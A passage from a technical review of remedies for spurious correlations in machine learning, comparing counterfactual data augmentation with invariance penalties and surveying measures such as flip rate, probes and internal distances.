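Xu and colleagues kept the originals in their augmented training set, as Huang and colleagues did with the coloured digits, where augmentation failed. The results differ because only in the coloured digits does the spurious feature add information beyond the core feature. In the simulated videos, the nuisance value gives no further information about the sound once the event and the scene are known. A model that outputs μ(e, c) is therefore optimal on both the originals and the copies, so keeping the originals does no harm. In the coloured digits, colour follows the flipped labels, so a model can predict the originals' labels better by using it.

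The squared-loss identity still holds for a pair made of an original and its copy, but the mean prediction now includes the prediction on the original. In the linear example, the original's s makes that mean more accurate, which produces the −w term in the loss. A developer can avoid this by discarding the originals, or by keeping them and making every example appear equally often with every value of the feature, so that the feature predicts nothing in the combined data.

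*Entangled by Design* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models that predict from tables of data. These models are in-context learners, which receive labelled examples (the context) along with each new case and predict its label without further training. In the paper's motivating example, a hospital measurement combines a patient's true health with an offset from the hospital's equipment. The offset does not affect recovery, but unmeasured patient characteristics link the two.

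Their theory covers ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. With unlimited examples, the weight on the spurious part of the measurement is

αρ / (α² + k)

where α is how strongly the spurious part appears in the measurement, ρ is its covariance with the label, and k is the strength of the ridge penalty. No finite k makes this zero unless ρ is zero. When α = 1, a larger k shrinks the weights on the core and spurious parts by the same factor, so the model's relative reliance on them does not change at all. This result is about penalising large weights. An invariance penalty acts only on changes caused by the spurious part, so the result does not apply to it.

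More data did not help either. Vlontzos and colleagues measured how much predictions changed when they replaced the spurious part, then divided that by the change when they replaced the core part. In simulations with a strong spurious link, this ratio rose from 2.00 with 16 examples in the context to 3.48 with 512.

They then tried different contexts of 64 examples with ridge regression and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. In the swap, they copied each example, replaced the copy's spurious part with one from a different hospital, and kept the label. The table shows the error at new hospitals when the spurious link is strong.

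| Context | Ridge: ratio | Ridge: error | TabPFN: ratio | TabPFN: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples pooled from all hospitals | 3.560 | 5.146 | 5.777 | 3.486 |
| Equal numbers from each hospital | 1.272 | 3.449 | 2.170 | 3.176 |
| Originals and swapped copies | 0.926 | 3.387 | 0.067 | 3.539 |

The swap works because it breaks the link between the spurious part and the label. Adding copies that repeated only the core part and the label lowered the ridge error to 3.796 but raised the ratio to 3.998, because the originals still contained the link and the copies did not counteract it.

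Ridge regression still relied somewhat on the spurious part when swapped copies were added to the context. The originals made up half of the context, so the correlation between the spurious part and the label fell only from 0.299 to 0.112. With the same kind of context, TabPFN lost nearly all of its reliance on the spurious part, and its response to the core part grew about ninefold. Vlontzos and colleagues suggest that TabPFN treats the pairs as evidence that the spurious part doesn't matter. Because no invariance penalty was used, this result strongly supports the view that edits can be enough, even with the originals present. TabPFN's error rose slightly, however, so less reliance on the spurious part doesn't necessarily mean better predictions.

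### Enough random draws

The identity averages over all the values the feature could take, but training uses only a sample of them, and the sampled values will have some chance correlation with the label noise. If the linear example had 100 training inputs, each with one random value of s, the weight on s would typically be about 0.07 in size. With 100 random values for each input, it would be about 0.007.

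Images can need many more randomly edited copies. Balestriero, Misra and LeCun (2022), in *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples*, calculated the exact average loss of linear models over random edits and compared it with estimates from sampled copies. For a single 64-by-64-pixel image, they needed between 1,000 and 10,000 randomly shifted copies to estimate the squared loss accurately. Using more images can reduce the number of copies needed for each, but even with thousands of MNIST digits they needed at least 50 copies per digit. With a small training set, 50 copies per digit still gave worse test results than the exact average.

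Colours from a short list are much easier to cover, since ten colours need only ten copies of each image. Ordinary training can also draw a new edit on every pass through the data, so the number of draws grows with training time. A penalty on pairs also has to sample edits and can miss values in the same way. But when few edits are drawn, the penalty's extra weight can help, as it did with Yang and colleagues' photographs.

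### Faithful edits and correct labels

Augmentation assumes that each copy's label is correct. That assumption may have caused problems when Vlontzos and colleagues applied their swap to 16,382 human pancreas cells measured with five sequencing technologies. They estimated which components of the data reflected the technology, and added an artificial link between the strongest of these and the label. Swapping the components cut the ratio from 3.416 to 0.379, but the error on other technologies rose from 1.74 to 9.12. They attribute the higher error to swapped cells that don't resemble the output of any real technology. The error may also have risen because they had calculated the label partly from one of the swapped components, so each copy kept a label that no longer matched its contents.

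An edit can also remove information the model should use. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, using photographs from wildlife cameras. The exact arrangement of trees behind an animal is a nuisance feature, but the habitat is a legitimate clue to the species. Their targeted augmentation pasted each animal onto backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded its species. This varied the background details while roughly preserving the habitat.

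On cameras absent from training, the F1 score (which combines missed and false detections, here averaged over species) was 30.2% without augmentation, 34.7% with backgrounds from any camera and 36.5% with the targeted backgrounds. In a similar test with bird recordings, the scores were 27.8% without augmentation, 33.7% with background sound from any region and 37.8% with sound from the same region. In both tests, most of the gain came from varying the backgrounds, and choosing them carefully added the rest.

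Gao and colleagues also analysed a linear model in which p features vary between cameras and some of them are useful. Randomising all p features adds a fixed amount of error, however many cameras the training data include. Without edits, the added error is at least 1 − D/p times that amount when the number of training cameras, D, is smaller than p. If only the spurious features are randomised, the added error shrinks towards zero as D grows. An invariance penalty applied to edits that randomise all p features would also push a model to ignore the useful ones.

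Their targeted edits achieved the best results at the time on two established benchmarks. Randomly varying the stain colour gave 90.5% accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, against 75.3% for the best competing method. The competitors included invariant risk minimisation, other group-based penalties, and general-purpose augmentations such as cropping and blending images. None applied a penalty to pairs made with the targeted edits, so the comparison supports choosing the right edit but doesn't test whether adding a penalty would have improved the results further. The benefit was smaller for CLIP, a large pretrained vision-language model, whose accuracy rose from 96.0% to 97.1% with the same stain edits.

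## Where neither method reaches: missed features and imperfect edits

The third view is that coverage matters most, because both methods rely on the same edited copies, and any gaps or mistakes in those copies affect both. If no copy changes a certain spurious feature, the penalty never measures the model's dependence on it, so raising λ makes no difference. If an edit accidentally changes a core feature, both methods train the model on the mistake.

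### Spurious features that no edit changes

Xu and colleagues proved that a single unedited feature can preserve the whole shortcut. Suppose every event in the training videos has its own colour, texture and background, and a developer edits only the colour and texture. A model could identify the event from the background alone and output that event's usual sound. Changing the colour or texture never changes this output, so the penalty is zero. The output is also right for every training video and every edited copy, so the ordinary loss is as low as it can be. Once the backgrounds are random, the model produces the wrong sounds. The edits rule out every such model only if they cover all three features.

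The proof shows that a shortcut remains available, but a network might not use it. Xu and colleagues tested this in a simulation with three spurious features, using a penalty on the outputs. The table shows the error when all three features are random at test time.

| How often each feature predicts the event | None edited | One edited | Two edited | All three edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1597 | 0.1710 | 0.2005 | 0.0001 |
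| 80% | 0.0040 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 60% | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

When each feature always predicted the event, editing one or two of them slightly increased the error. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern with four features and attribute it to the model relying more on the remaining shortcuts. A rough calculation shows why this could raise the error. If a model averages predictions from three features that are all random at test time, its expected squared error is 4/3 of the variance of the correct answers. With two features it is 3/2, and with one it is 2, because averaging fewer predictions cancels less of their error.

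Partial editing fails in the top row because each feature is a perfect predictor in training, so the model can rely on the one that remains after the other two are removed. At 80%, a model that relied on any one feature would get many training videos wrong, so training favours recognising the event itself. Each feature then has only a small influence, which editing can remove separately. But ordinary training had already brought the error down to 0.0040, so editing was gradually reducing an error that was already small.

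Some of that remainder may be due to unfinished learning. In a test with one spurious feature that tracked the event with a strength of 0.95, the error from ordinary training fell from 0.0099 after 400 steps to 0.0012 after 6,000. When the feature always tracked the event, the error rose from 0.1046 to 0.1320 over the same period.

### How removing one shortcut can expose another

In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the spurious features add no information once the model knows the event. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear model in which the core feature is sometimes wrong, so every spurious feature adds information. In logistic regression with unlimited data, each feature contributes its log-odds of being right. A core feature that is right 80% of the time contributes log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and a spurious feature that is right 90% of the time contributes 2.20. The contributions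 of features that point to the correct label are added, the others are subtracted, and the model is right if the total is above zero. Editing a feature at random in every training input reduces its contribution to zero.

Suppose the background and a watermark are both right 90% of the time. On a photograph with a misleading background and a helpful watermark, the total is 1.39 − 2.20 + 2.20 = 1.39, so the model is right. If the developer edits only the watermark, the total becomes 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, and the model is wrong because the watermark no longer cancels out the background. Earlier researchers named this the Whac-a-Mole effect, because suppressing one shortcut makes another more visible.

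In the worst case, when both features mislead, the total still improves from −3.01 to −0.81. Alavi proved that worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of features that the model handles worst, never falls as coverage grows. Full coverage is not always necessary. If the watermark were right only 70% of the time, it would contribute 0.85, and editing the background alone would be enough because the core feature would outweigh the watermark.

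A similar rule holds when every feature is always right in training, but with each feature's squared size in place of its log-odds. In this model, even a perfectly predictive shortcut causes no errors if the core feature is large enough. Xu and colleagues deliberately made the event harder to read than the nuisance features, which helps explain why they found no benefit until they edited all the nuisance features.

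Alavi tested the theory on photographs of cats and dogs with four added features: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on similar images and 0% on the worst group. Editing all four features raised accuracy on the worst group to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Before all four were edited, editing a helpful feature while another was still misleading lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. In a version with eight features, editing four did not make the network ignore the other four, and accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only unedited features were misleading.

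Further editing was predicted not to affect images whose misleading features were all covered, but accuracy on them fell by 8.5 points. Alavi attributes this to hard-to-recognise animals that the network had classified correctly only with the help of the spurious features.

The effect was smaller in a pretrained network that classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds. The background matched the label in 95% of images, and a watermark matched it in 90%. Editing only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Editing only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% without edits, 85.8% with edited watermarks, 93.4% with edited backgrounds and 98.2% with both edited.

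### Edits that follow a pattern

People who edit examples by hand may keep making the same few changes. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) studies texts in which writers changed as few words as possible to reverse the correct label. Unlike the edits discussed so far, these change a core feature and leave the spurious features alone. The spurious features then appear equally often with both labels, so they no longer predict the label. As with the rotated 6s and 9s, a penalty on the difference in outputs would not suit these pairs, whose labels differ.

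In a linear model, Joshi and He showed that such edits completely remove the model's reliance on spurious features if they change every core feature. If they change only some, the unedited core features appear with both labels, as the spurious features do, and the model stops relying on them too. This can be worse than not editing. In their setup, if the edited features carry a quarter of the squared signal in the core features, the squared gap from the ideal predictor is 0.30, compared with 0.17 without edits.

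The experiments used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, trained on 700 original examples and 700 edited ones with the same model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. When every training edit inserted words, the model trained on edited examples had 79.3% accuracy on other insertions, while the model trained on ordinary examples had 74.9%. On edits that added or removed a negation, their accuracies were 55.0% and 69.3%, respectively.

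Broader edits transferred better. Training on examples with short phrases replaced gave 77.1% accuracy on test examples in which single words had changed, against 75.2% for training on ordinary examples. In a question-answering task, training on single-word changes beat training on ordinary data for all five kinds of edit in the test. Joshi and He found that accuracy on a different inference dataset rose when they included more kinds of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, so the variety of the edits limited what the model learned.

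The edits also strengthened a shortcut in the original data, where sentences with words such as "not" were more likely to be contradictions. On test sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

Even a careful editor can introduce bias by guessing how a text came about. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, give the example of a model that predicts whether a product review is helpful, where the reviewer's opinion of the product is a nuisance feature. A positive-sounding review probably comes from a sincere reviewer who liked the product, but it could come from a sarcastic one who disliked it. In their example, the sincere reviewer would have written a negative review if they had disliked the product, while the sarcastic one would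 have written a neutral review if they had liked it. An editor who assumes sincerity writes only the negative version, so training doesn't require the model to treat the neutral version the same as the original.

For example, let the input be X = Z + 2U, where the nuisance feature Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. An input of 1 can come from Z = 1 and U = 0, or from Z = −1 and U = 1, which is twice as likely. An editor who assumes the more likely case and changes Z to 1 produces a copy with X = 3. Editing −1 in the same way produces −3. A model can therefore give one output for 1 and 3 and a different one for −1 and −3 without a penalty on any edited pair. But 1 and −1 are also a counterfactual pair when U is 0, so the model is not counterfactually invariant.

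Mouli and colleagues proved that guessing the most likely explanation never imposes a stronger condition than true counterfactual invariance and sometimes, as in this case, imposes a weaker one. They propose making copies for every likely explanation, or sampling explanations according to their probability. They did not measure how often real editors make this mistake.

### Edits that change the core feature

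Automatic editing can also produce copies with wrong labels. A program that replaces the background of an animal photograph may alter the animal too, and the model that checks the edits may fail to detect the change. Alavi calls such a copy a false accept and derives how many a linear model can tolerate.

Missed features and faulty edits make each other worse. False accepts make the core feature look less reliable, but the model gets every group right only if the core feature outweighs all the unedited spurious features combined. If the core feature is right 80% of the time and a fraction δ of the copies are false accepts, it appears to be right only 0.8 − 0.6δ of the time. The limit on δ is then 1/6 when one unedited feature is right 70% of the time, and 1/2 when every spurious feature is edited.

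The tolerance can disappear when an unedited feature predicts the labels perfectly. A linear model that fits every example must also fit the false accept, whose core feature contradicts its label. A single such copy can make the model ignore the core feature entirely. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one false accept reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights prevented this.

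In the bird photographs, Alavi created false accepts by pasting in a bird of the other class while keeping the original label. When edits changed only the background, 5% false accepts cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. When edits changed both features, with 10% false accepts, accuracy was 96.9% without an invariance penalty and 85.9% with one. As with Yang and colleagues' heavier edits, the penalty probably lowered accuracy by making the model's outputs more similar for images with different correct labels.

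Alavi proposes a safeguard called PEEL. It tries candidate edits, keeps those that change the model's output more than irrelevant edits do, and has a small sample of each kind checked for false accepts before retraining. On the bird photographs, it rejected the swapped birds and reached 98.2% on the worst group, the same as editing both known features. Without the check, it reached 85.6%.

These results used exact edits, which were possible because Alavi had assembled the images from separate parts. When a generative model made the edits, worst-group accuracy on the same task was 78.9%. The generated edits rarely damaged the bird, but in Alavi's tests only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the true background. On a celebrity-photo task where the spurious feature was gender, training with generated edits did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 42.8% against 44.8%.

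### Using pairs that are only roughly right

Small errors may also affect every pair. For instance, two scans of one patient on different machines will differ in posture as well as in machine artefacts. In *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied how to use such noisy pairs.

A linear model gives both members of a pair the same output only if its weights are perpendicular to the difference between the two inputs. If the members differ only in spurious features, each new difference rules out one direction of spurious variation, so 20 suitably varied pairs are enough to remove 20 spurious features. Noisy pairs also differ in accidental ways, so 100 of them would rule out 100 directions, including many that the model needs. Adding noisy pairs can therefore make the model worse if it has to give exactly the same output for both members of every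 pair.

Their method, noisy counterfactual matching, uses singular value decomposition to find the r directions that account for most of the variation across the differences. It then forbids the model to use those directions but leaves the others available. Bai and colleagues proved that the error in a new setting is at most the training error (doubled for squared loss) plus a term for any spurious variation that the forbidden directions miss. If r is too small, some of the shortcut remains, but if r is too large, the model loses useful features and the training error rises. In a simulation with 20 spurious features, the best r was close to 20 when the noise was low and somewhat higher when the noise was high.

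Noisy counterfactual matching was also tested on images, using a linear classifier trained on features from CLIP. On the coloured digits, test accuracy was 9.3% after ordinary training and 69.3% with the new method. MatchDG, an older method that brings the internal representations of all pairs together, scored 18.1% with the same kind of pairs. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, worst-group accuracy was 78.1% with ordinary training, 81.2% with the new method and 53.6% with MatchDG.

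These large gaps suggest that how a method treats the noise in the pairs can matter a great deal, even when the pairs are equally good. The gaps do not show that pairs are necessary, though, because a method that blends training images without pairs also scored 69.3% on the digits. The pairs also have to be roughly right, since worst-group accuracy on the birds fell to 26.9% with random pairs.

### Doing without edits

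All these methods need someone to identify the spurious features, or at least to collect pairs that differ mainly in them. Bai and colleagues explain that some such knowledge is needed because a cause and an effect of the label may both predict it in training, and the data alone cannot show which relation will hold elsewhere. A method that doesn't use edits has to rely on an assumption in place of that knowledge.

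*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) assumes that spurious features correlate more strongly with the label than core features do. Its method, SITAR, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The autoencoder's training aims to make each number capture a separate property, such as colour or stroke width. SITAR measures how strongly each number correlates with the label and adds random noise to that number in proportion. The classifier learns to predict the label from the noisy list, and an invariance penalty discourages differences between its outputs on the clean and noisy lists.

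Pal and colleagues showed that, when the noise is small, this approximately penalizes the classifier's sensitivity to each number, weighted by the square of that number's correlation with the label. A number with a correlation of 0.7 gets 49 times the weight of one with a correlation of 0.1. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the spurious feature, but if a core feature has the stronger correlation, the method suppresses the core feature instead.

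On the usual coloured digits, the assumption is true by construction because colour predicts the label better than shape does. One of the numbers had a correlation of about 0.72, and changing it altered the colour but mostly preserved the shape. Even when colour matched the label in every training image, SITAR scored 70.3% on images with the colours reversed. Ordinary training and two methods that give more weight to difficult examples all scored 0%, since the training data contained no exceptions for them to use. When colour was uninformative in training, SITAR was less accurate than ordinary training on similar images, scoring 68.8% against 74.4%.

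In this test, adding noise without the penalty (λ = 0) left test accuracy at the level of ordinary training, while λ values from 1 to 10 brought it close to the highest accuracy possible from shape alone. The noise blurred the colour without fully randomising it, so the classifier could still read it from the noisy list. The method also failed when the noise was equally strong for every number in the list, or when the autoencoder mixed colour with other properties.

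Real photographs are harder to separate into independent properties. Pal and colleagues removed all the exceptions from the training data and measured worst-group accuracy. SITAR raised it from 27.5% to 58.9% for hair colour, with gender as the spurious feature, but only from 23.9% to 31.0% for waterbirds and landbirds. They attribute the smaller gain to the difficulty of isolating a complex background. With a pretrained network and the usual exceptions in the training data, SITAR reached 87.3% on the birds, against 72.6% for ordinary training and 86.7% for one of the reweighting methods. They chose the settings for this test by worst-group accuracy on held-out images, which still requires labels for the spurious feature.

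## How residual dependence is measured

A model can have either accuracy or counterfactual invariance without the other, so a remedy can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Besides measuring accuracy, researchers compare a model's outputs on counterfactual pairs and look for traces of the spurious feature in its internal layers.

### Accuracy after the correlation is broken

The most common test measures accuracy on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, a penalty on the model's output raised accuracy from 16.0% to 93.0% when the colours were random, and lowered it from 100% to 98% when the colours matched the digits as usual.

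If the feature still predicts the label in the test data, researchers can split the data into a majority group, where the feature agrees with the label, and a minority group, where it doesn't. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, in *Causal Effect Regularization*, report average group accuracy:

(accuracy on the majority group + accuracy on the minority group) / 2

A model that scores 95% when the spurious feature agrees with the label and 65% when it disagrees has the same 80% average as a model that scores 80% in both cases. Worst-group accuracy would distinguish them, but a low average or worst-group accuracy can also mean that the model is bad at recognising the core feature.

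A model can be equally accurate in every group and still depend on the spurious feature. Suppose a two-class model classifies 80 of 100 digits correctly when they are coloured red, and 80 of the same 100 when they are coloured green. If the two sets of 20 errors don't overlap, recolouring the digits changes 40 of the 100 answers while accuracy stays at 80%.

Group accuracy and paired tests ranked methods differently in Kumar and colleagues' experiment on tweets. The models predicted a tweet's sentiment, with the author's race as the spurious feature, and the language model GPT-3 made the pairs by rewriting race-specific wording. Augmentation gave the highest average group accuracy, but the resulting model's predictions changed more within pairs than an ordinarily trained model's did. Kumar and colleagues' own penalty gave the smallest changes, with accuracy similar to ordinary training.

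Their penalty pulls the output difference within each pair towards an estimate of the feature's true effect on the label, so it is not quite an invariance penalty. That effect should be about zero for race, but their two estimates were 0.31 and 0.37 when the correlation was strongest. They also found similar accuracy but different sensitivity on digits whose rotation was spurious. That result is weak evidence about augmentation, because the augmentation method had to detect the spurious feature automatically and failed to detect rotation.

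### Flips and output differences

The flip rate is the share of pairs whose predicted class changes:

flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷ(xᵢ) ≠ ŷ(x̃ᵢ)]

Here ŷ is the predicted class, n is the number of pairs, and the bracket is 1 when the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. If 3 of 20 pairs differ, the flip rate is 15%. The measure ignores any change in predicted probability that doesn't cross the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, but a much larger drop from 0.99 to 0.51 does not.

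The mean output difference avoids the threshold:

mean output difference = (1/n) Σ |f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ)|

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) use a paired test for text, called the counterfactual token fairness gap, in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. They replace identity terms in a comment, average the absolute change in the model's score over the edited copies, and average the result over comments. Their baseline toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance, a gap of 0.96. Other researchers have applied paired tests to robot policies and to causal questions with altered variable names.

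These measures can rank the same two models differently. For example, suppose two models are tested on four digits, each shown in red and in green. Model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on every red digit and 0.55 on every green one. Model B gives it 0.80 on both versions of three digits, and 0.52 and 0.48 on the two versions of the fourth.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
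| Accuracy over both colours | 100% | 87.5% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 25% |
| Mean output difference | 0.35 | 0.01 |

Model A's outputs depend on colour far more, yet it does better on accuracy and flip rate.

The formula uses absolute differences because changes in opposite directions would otherwise cancel. Averaging signed differences shows only whether an edit tends to raise or lower the output. Suppose swapping an identity term raises one comment's toxicity score from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers another's from 0.7 to 0.3. The mean signed difference is zero, but the mean absolute difference is 0.4 and both comments change class.

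An average of absolute differences can still hide rare failures. If 2 of 100 pairs differ by 0.96 and the rest agree exactly, the mean difference is only about 0.019. Garg and colleagues' formal definition of counterfactual fairness is stricter because it requires every pair to differ by no more than a chosen amount ε.

The result also depends on whether outputs are compared as probabilities or log-odds, the scale on which many classifiers compute their scores. A change from 0.990 to 0.999 is only 0.009 in probability but 2.3 in log-odds, while a change from 0.50 to 0.60 is 0.10 in probability but only 0.41 in log-odds. Garg and colleagues measured the gap in probabilities but applied their penalty to log-odds, so the pairs with the largest penalty did not necessarily have the largest measured gap.

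A paired test also assumes that both members of a pair should get the same answer. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is arguably more toxic than "That's so straight", because people use the first as an insult, so different scores may be correct. They focused their evaluation on comments that human raters had labelled nontoxic, where they expected fewer such cases. They also kept 12 identity terms out of training to check whether a remedy worked on terms its edits had not covered.

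Fairness tests that compare groups can miss changes in a model's answers within pairs, just as group-based penalties can. Equality of odds, a common test of this kind, requires a classifier to have the same true positive and false positive rates for each group. Garg and colleagues describe how a model could pass this test but fail on pairs. If two identity terms appear in different kinds of comment, the model can classify all the real comments correctly and still go wrong whenever someone swaps the terms. A model can also pass on pairs but fail equality of odds, if it gives both members of every pair the same answer but is right only in the contexts where one of the terms usually appears.

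### Distances inside the network

Internal measures compare a layer's activations, written h(x), on the two members of a pair. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, uses a normalised distance:

I(h) = average of ‖h(x̃) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If h(x) = (3, 4) and h(x̃) = (3, 5), the distance is 1/5, or 0.2. Dividing by the length of h(x) makes layers with different scales easier to compare, but it also makes the score depend on activations the edit doesn't affect. If the layer had a third unit that always equalled 12, the distance would fall to 1/13, or 0.077, even though the layer would contain as much information about the edit as before.

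Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, score each unit separately. Their normalised variance is

average variance across edits of the same input / average variance across inputs under the same edit

Suppose a unit's activation is 2 for one digit in red and 4 in green, and 8 and 10 for another digit in the same colours. The variance across colours is 2 for each digit, and the variance across digits is 18 for each colour, so the ratio of the first to the second is 0.11. A ratio of 0 means changing the colour has no effect on the unit, and a ratio of 1 means it matters as much as changing the digit.

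The score is infinite for a unit that is 0 for every red digit and 1 for every green one, because the unit has no variance across digits. A unit that never changes gives 0/0, which Quiroga and colleagues set to 1. A unit that responds equally to colour and digit also scores 1. They found that a network's scores were stable across random starting weights but changed with the dataset and the kind of edit, so a score from one dataset may not apply to another. They contrast such measures with accuracy tests on transformed inputs, which don't show where in the network any invariance arises.

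### Layer-wise scores in augmented networks

A layer can respond to an edit in two ways. It may lose the information that the edit changed, or it may keep that information in a different form. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, separate the two with scores for geometric edits such as rotation. For each layer, they find pairs of weightings, wᵢ for the original image and vᵢ for the edited one, over positions in the image. They choose the weightings so that the two weighted sums of activations correlate as strongly as possible. With r such pairs and correlations ρᵢ, the scores are

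equivariance = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ

invariance = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ · |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|

The cosine is 1 if the two weightings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. High equivariance means that a linear map can recover the spatial information from the layer. High invariance also requires the information to stay in the same place. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 and cosines of 0.8 and 0.2, the equivariance score is 0.70 and the invariance score is 0.41.

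Lin and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-100 with and without small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Augmentation raised invariance in the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41, and equivariance in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62. In a network that outlines objects, augmentation raised invariance in the layer between the encoder and the decoder from about 0.09 to 0.18. The internal layers therefore became more stable with augmentation but were still not close to invariant.

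A low invariance score does not mean that augmentation left a shortcut in place, because the network may keep information that it never uses. Rotation did not predict the label in the images that Lin and colleagues used, and their study did not compare augmentation with an invariance penalty. The scores detect only linear relations, and the study did not test edits such as recolouring, which leave every object where it was.

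Measuring whether a model's output stays stable under an unrelated edit cannot distinguish robust features from shortcuts. For example, a classifier that relies on grass may be perfectly stable when the photograph is rotated. This is less of a problem with counterfactual pairs that change the grass itself.

### Probes for the spurious feature

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's frozen activations to predict the nuisance feature:

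probe accuracy = share of held-out inputs whose nuisance value the probe predicts correctly

A probe's accuracy has to be compared with chance. An accuracy of 0.90 in identifying a digit's colour is further above chance with ten colours, where guessing gives 0.10, than with two, where guessing gives 0.50. In Xu and colleagues' simulated sound generator, the nuisance feature was a material with eight possible values, so guessing gives about 0.125. A linear probe recovered the material with an accuracy of 1.0 after ordinary training and 0.24 with the penalty. The probe could still identify the event, which was the core feature, every time, so the penalty had removed most of the accessible information about the material and kept the information about the event.

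A linear probe can miss information that later layers can use. Suppose two units each take the values 1 and −1 equally often, and the digit is red whenever they agree. A linear probe on the two units cannot do better than chance, but a later layer can recover the colour by multiplying them. High probe accuracy, in turn, shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

### Why internal sensitivity does not prove reliance

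A predictor can be written as f(x) = c(h(x)), where h produces the internal representation and the head c turns it into an output. Many combinations of h and c produce the same f, and together they form that predictor's fiber. Sevetlidis proved that one can tell from f whether h has a given property exactly when all combinations in the fiber have it or none do, because f alone doesn't determine which combination the network contains.

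It is easy to construct two that differ. Take any network, append some extra information q(x) to its representation, and let the head ignore it:

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)) and c′(u, v) = c(u)

Suppose a network represents a digit as h = (3, 4) whether the digit is red or green, so the normalised distance between the two representations is zero. A new network adds a coordinate q, which is 0 for red and 5 for green, but its later layers ignore q, so it gives the same output as the old one on every input. The distance between the red and green digits, divided by the length of h, is now 5/5 = 1. A probe can read the colour perfectly from q, but the model's reliance on colour is still zero.

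Sevetlidis did this with a trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a ten-category counterpart of CIFAR-100. The extra information was a learned code for edits such as flips, rotations and colour changes. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 93.13% and no prediction changed. But a probe's accuracy at identifying the edit rose from 59.5% to 79.1%, and the normalised distance under colour changes rose by 0.154. Appending random numbers instead left the probe at 59.4%. These results show that a network can be internally sensitive to an edit without relying on it, but because the networks are artificial, the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

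Dependence in the representation and dependence in the output coincide if the head never maps different representations to the same output, because any change in the representation then changes the output too. Most classifiers don't meet this condition, since they reduce hundreds of activations to a few class scores.

Sevetlidis also trained networks on the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, and for each method chose the version whose validation accuracy and loss were closest to those of ordinary training. The bottleneck methods limit how much information the representation can hold. The invariance penalty targeted general image transformations rather than the background. The table shows averages over ten runs, with the internal distance also measured under image transformations.

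| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Background probe | Internal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0% | 88.7% | 0.387 |
| Bottleneck | 55.2% | 82.1% | 0.278 |
| Variational bottleneck | 54.5% | 85.5% | 0.444 |
| Invariance penalty | 63.1% | 89.3% | 0.326 |

The bottleneck had the lowest probe accuracy and the lowest internal distance, but the penalty had the highest worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy varied by 8 to 12 points between runs of the same method, so the ranking of methods on this measure is uncertain. The probe results varied much less, and they provide no evidence that making the background harder to decode made the networks more robust.

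### Auditing with a different generator

Comparing a model's outputs on pairs of inputs meant to differ only in the spurious feature tests reliance more directly, but only if the pairs are well made. If the same generator makes both the training copies and the test pairs, a model can pass by learning to give the same output before and after that generator's edits, including any artefacts they leave, and might still fail when the feature really changes.

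In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used separate generators for this reason. Their classifiers detected effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The spurious feature was the view, meaning whether the X-ray beam entered from the patient's front or back. They built ten training sets with increasingly strong links between effusion and view. In the first, effusion appeared in 9.9% of images from one view and 17.9% of images from the other. In the last, it appeared in 0.6% and 81.0%.

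They then changed the view in each test image and counted how often the classifier's prediction changed (the flip rate). The flip rate rose from 11% with the weakest link to 47% with the strongest. Over the same range, the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) As a control, they flipped, shifted and recoloured the originals slightly without changing the view. The flip rate for these edits stayed flat as the link grew stronger, so the rise did not reflect a general loss of stability.

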